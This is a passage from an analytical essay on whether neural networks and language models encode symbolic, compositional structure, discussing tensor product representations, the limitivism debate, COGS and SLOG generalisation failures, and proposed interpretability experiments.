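The same results bear on an older dispute about whether networks can do without symbols. People understand sentences they have never heard, and as Russin and colleagues recount, Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and others explained this by compositionality. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on its words and how they combine, someone who knows the words and the rules can understand any new sentence. Other explanations of the time, such as learned associations between stimuli and responses, could not account for an unlimited number of sentences, so an internal system of rules and symbols seemed "the only game in town".

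McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of what this means for networks:

- **Eliminativism:** the success of networks shows that theories of the mind do not need symbols. Symbolic theories are at best rough descriptions of what a network does.
- **Implementationalism:** a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.
- **Limitivism:** networks approach symbol systems in some limit, but in practice realise them only approximately. Smolensky proposed this in 1988.

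McCoy and colleagues reject eliminativism because editing the pairs of words and roles in GPT-OSS changed its answers as predicted. They reject implementationalism because those edits worked only about 90% of the time. The second argument is weak by itself. People wrote the roles for GPT-OSS, so some edits may have failed because the roles were slightly wrong, whatever the network's own symbols are like.

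The more interesting evidence comes from decoders that reconstruct a sentence from the vector of its full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reproduced 71% of the varied sentences from the model's own vectors, but 96% from vectors rebuilt with bidirectional positional roles. This is surprising because the decoder had trained only on the model's own vectors.

According to McCoy and colleagues, GPT-OSS's vectors have an imprecise symbolic structure. The decoder learns to rely on that structure, and the imprecision causes its mistakes. The decoder does better on the rebuilt vectors because they have the same structure without the imprecision. On this view, the structure must be present in the original vectors, or the decoder could not have learned to use it. But it is present only approximately, as limitivism predicts.

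### Does 96% against 71% favour limitivism?

The first half of that argument is convincing. A decoder would be unlikely to do so well with sums built from words and their positions if the vectors it learned from were organised completely differently. The second half depends on what rebuilding the vectors removes from them.

The rebuilding model receives the correct words and positions. For each combination of word and position, it learns a contribution that fits many sentences at once, so anything peculiar to one sentence tends to average out. This can make the words easier to decode. Suppose a vector is a single number, *tutor* contributes 0, *teacher* contributes 1, and the rest of the sentence adds 0.6, −0.6, 0 or 0. A decoder that answers *teacher* above 0.5 and *tutor* below it is wrong in two of the eight cases, *tutor* plus 0.6 and *teacher* minus 0.6, so its accuracy is 75%. The rebuilt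 values are the averages, 0 and 1, which the decoder always gets right.

Zhang and McCoy's results show signs of the same averaging. In ModernBERT, replacing one subject with another changes the vector in a similar direction whatever the rest of the sentence is. These changes have an average cosine of 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with the change the TPR predicts. If each change were a common direction plus an unrelated deviation, its cosine with the common direction would be √0.89, also about 0.94.

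In the small example, the 0.6 could be a failure to store the word precisely, or it could equally be other information the network stores, such as what the next sentence is likely to be about. The decoder has to reproduce the sentence, so it would treat either one as noise. In the second case, the network has a precise record of the words mixed with something else, and "approximately symbolic" would be misleading.

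McCoy and colleagues partly allow for this, writing that the deviations may be useful, for instance by letting a network combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of language. If so, the improvement from 71% to 96% measures how much the other information disturbs one particular decoder, not how far the network falls short of a symbol system.

An implementationalist could point to an ordinary computer. The voltages in its circuits vary around their ideal values, but nobody concludes that the computer is only approximately digital, because the variation doesn't affect its results. By the same reasoning, a network's deviations matter only if they affect its own behaviour. When GPT-OSS received only rebuilt vectors, which removed the deviations from its input, its accuracy barely changed on any task. It did not improve as the decoder did, even on syllogisms, where it had plenty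 of room to improve. The deviations seem to have been mostly irrelevant to the model on these tasks, which fits implementationalism at least as well as limitivism.

That conclusion might not extend to ordinary text, because a short symbolic program could solve all six tasks. An eliminativist could reply that symbols fit well only because the researchers chose symbolic tasks, and that the deviations would matter most in conversation or fiction.

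Two experiments could help distinguish some of these readings. The first is to train a larger decoder, or train one on more sentences, to test whether GPT-OSS's own vectors lack the missing information. If accuracy rose from 71% to nearly 96%, the vectors contained the information and the first decoder had failed to separate it from the rest. The second is to swap the deviations between two sentences while keeping the words and roles the same. If GPT-OSS then continued the text differently, that would show it uses the deviations.

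Limitivism needs a more definite prediction. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit is relevant, naming five candidates: more training, more computation (such as a larger network), greater numerical precision, less noise, and soft choices that come closer to all-or-nothing ones. Because the limit could be any of these, almost any result that is good but not perfect counts in limitivism's favour. The Pythia models come in several sizes, with saved versions from throughout training, so one could measure whether the part of their vectors that a TPR fails to explain is smaller in larger or longer-trained models. If it were the same or larger, more computation and more training would look doubtful as the relevant limits.

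### The hedgehog problem

Many networks look like the speaker who knows a rule on the first of Evans's two tests, which is inspecting internal states, but they have often looked like the memoriser on the second, which is using a new word in other sentences.

Much of the evidence for the second test comes from COGS, a benchmark that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020. A network reads English sentences and must produce a formal description of their meaning. Some words appear in only one grammatical role during training. According to McCoy and colleagues' summary of the results, networks that had seen *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object, even though they had seen many other nouns as objects.

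Other tests from that period had similar results. According to *CompoST* (2025), networks trained on COGS also often failed when a verb's participants appeared in a different arrangement, as in *gave the book to Mary* and *gave Mary the book*. Transformers tested on database questions did well when the questions resembled those in training, but their accuracy fell sharply when the parts formed new structures.

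These failures seem incompatible with TPRs, because a network that has vectors for *hedgehog* and "object" should be able to bind them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may make representations regular only for combinations in the training data, just as the vector for *queen* would be arbitrary if the word had never occurred there.

The comparison is inexact because *hedgehog* did occur in training. It corresponds to *queen* only if we treat "*hedgehog* as object" as a separate table entry, and whether networks have such a table is the question at issue. McCoy and colleagues use the comparison to show what is possible in principle, and leave it to future work to determine whether anything similar happens in networks that are more than tables.

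Their withheld-pair tests don't contradict the explanation, because they withheld pairs only from the rebuilding model and not from the networks under study.

Researchers could use the rebuilding method to find where the failure occurs. They could train an encoder and decoder without *hedgehog* as an object, fit a TPR to the encoder's vectors, and calculate what the vector for *the cat saw the hedgehog* should be. If the decoder gave the right meaning for the calculated vector but not for the encoder's own, the failure would be in the encoder. If it failed with both, regular vectors would not be enough, because the decoder would have learned to handle only familiar combinations.

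### New words in old places, and new places

New combinations can be lexical, with a familiar word in a role that only other words had in training, or structural. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) classes 18 of the 21 categories in COGS as lexical and three as structural. A later test, SLOG, adds 17 structural categories but uses the same 32,755 training examples, which contain no relative clauses and no questions with words such as *who*. Some of its test sentences contain these constructions. Others have phrases nested more deeply than in training, or a modifier on the subject where training had it only on the object.

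What a TPR can explain differs between lexical and structural cases. In the lexical cases, the network already has a vector for the word and another for the role, and only the combination is new. In many structural cases, the role is new, so the network hasn't learned a vector for it. If the network treats "noun inside a phrase inside the subject" as an indivisible role, it can't build that vector from ones it has already learned. It would need to assemble the role from smaller parts, as it assembles a sentence from words and roles.

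Smolensky's original theory allows such nested structures, but the rebuilding experiments with language models used fixed lists of roles. The withheld-pair tests are also lexical, since every word and role in them was familiar. They provide no evidence that a language model could represent a role it had never encountered.

*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) also points out that accuracy does not show which distinctions a learner has to ignore to generalise. To use *hedgehog* as an object, for example, a learner has to treat it as interchangeable with nouns it has already seen as objects. For each type of case in COGS, the study lists the words or structures that a learner would need to treat as equivalent. Someone interpreting a network could use a similar list to work out which vectors should resemble each other before the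 network can succeed.

### What newer models can do

COGS can't be applied directly to a current language model, because the model's training text almost certainly includes many sentences with *hedgehog* as an object. A fair test needs combinations of words or operations that don't appear in the training text, but few people know exactly what that text contains. The introduction to the 2026 study of structural identification describes large language models as unreliable on new combinations of familiar parts, but the study doesn't measure this.

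*COGITAO* (2025) reports measurements on visual puzzles rather than language. The models had to transform patterns on a grid, such as by moving a shape up and then rotating it. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both since replaced by newer models, did reasonably well on familiar tasks and when the size of the grid or the objects changed, but their accuracy fell steeply when familiar transformations appeared in new combinations. They did significantly better when each transformation had a meaningful name, such as "rotate90", than when it had a code, such as "t1", and they had to work out its meaning from examples.

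The effect of the names suggests that part of the difficulty was in identifying the operations rather than combining them. A meaningful name lets a model use what it has learned about rotation. A person would probably also find the coded version harder. Claims about grammar call for the same comparison with sentences. For example, a prompt could introduce a made-up noun only as a subject and then require it as an object.

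There are reasons to expect language models to do better at this than the small networks of 2018 to 2020. Russin and colleagues argue that training on large amounts of text is a kind of metalearning, or learning to learn, and can teach networks to generalise compositionally. An article may introduce an unfamiliar name as the subject of one sentence and use it as the object of the next. Predicting such text rewards a model for handling new words in roles where it has not yet seen them. A network trained on COGS has much less opportunity to learn this, because *hedgehog* stays in the same role throughout training.
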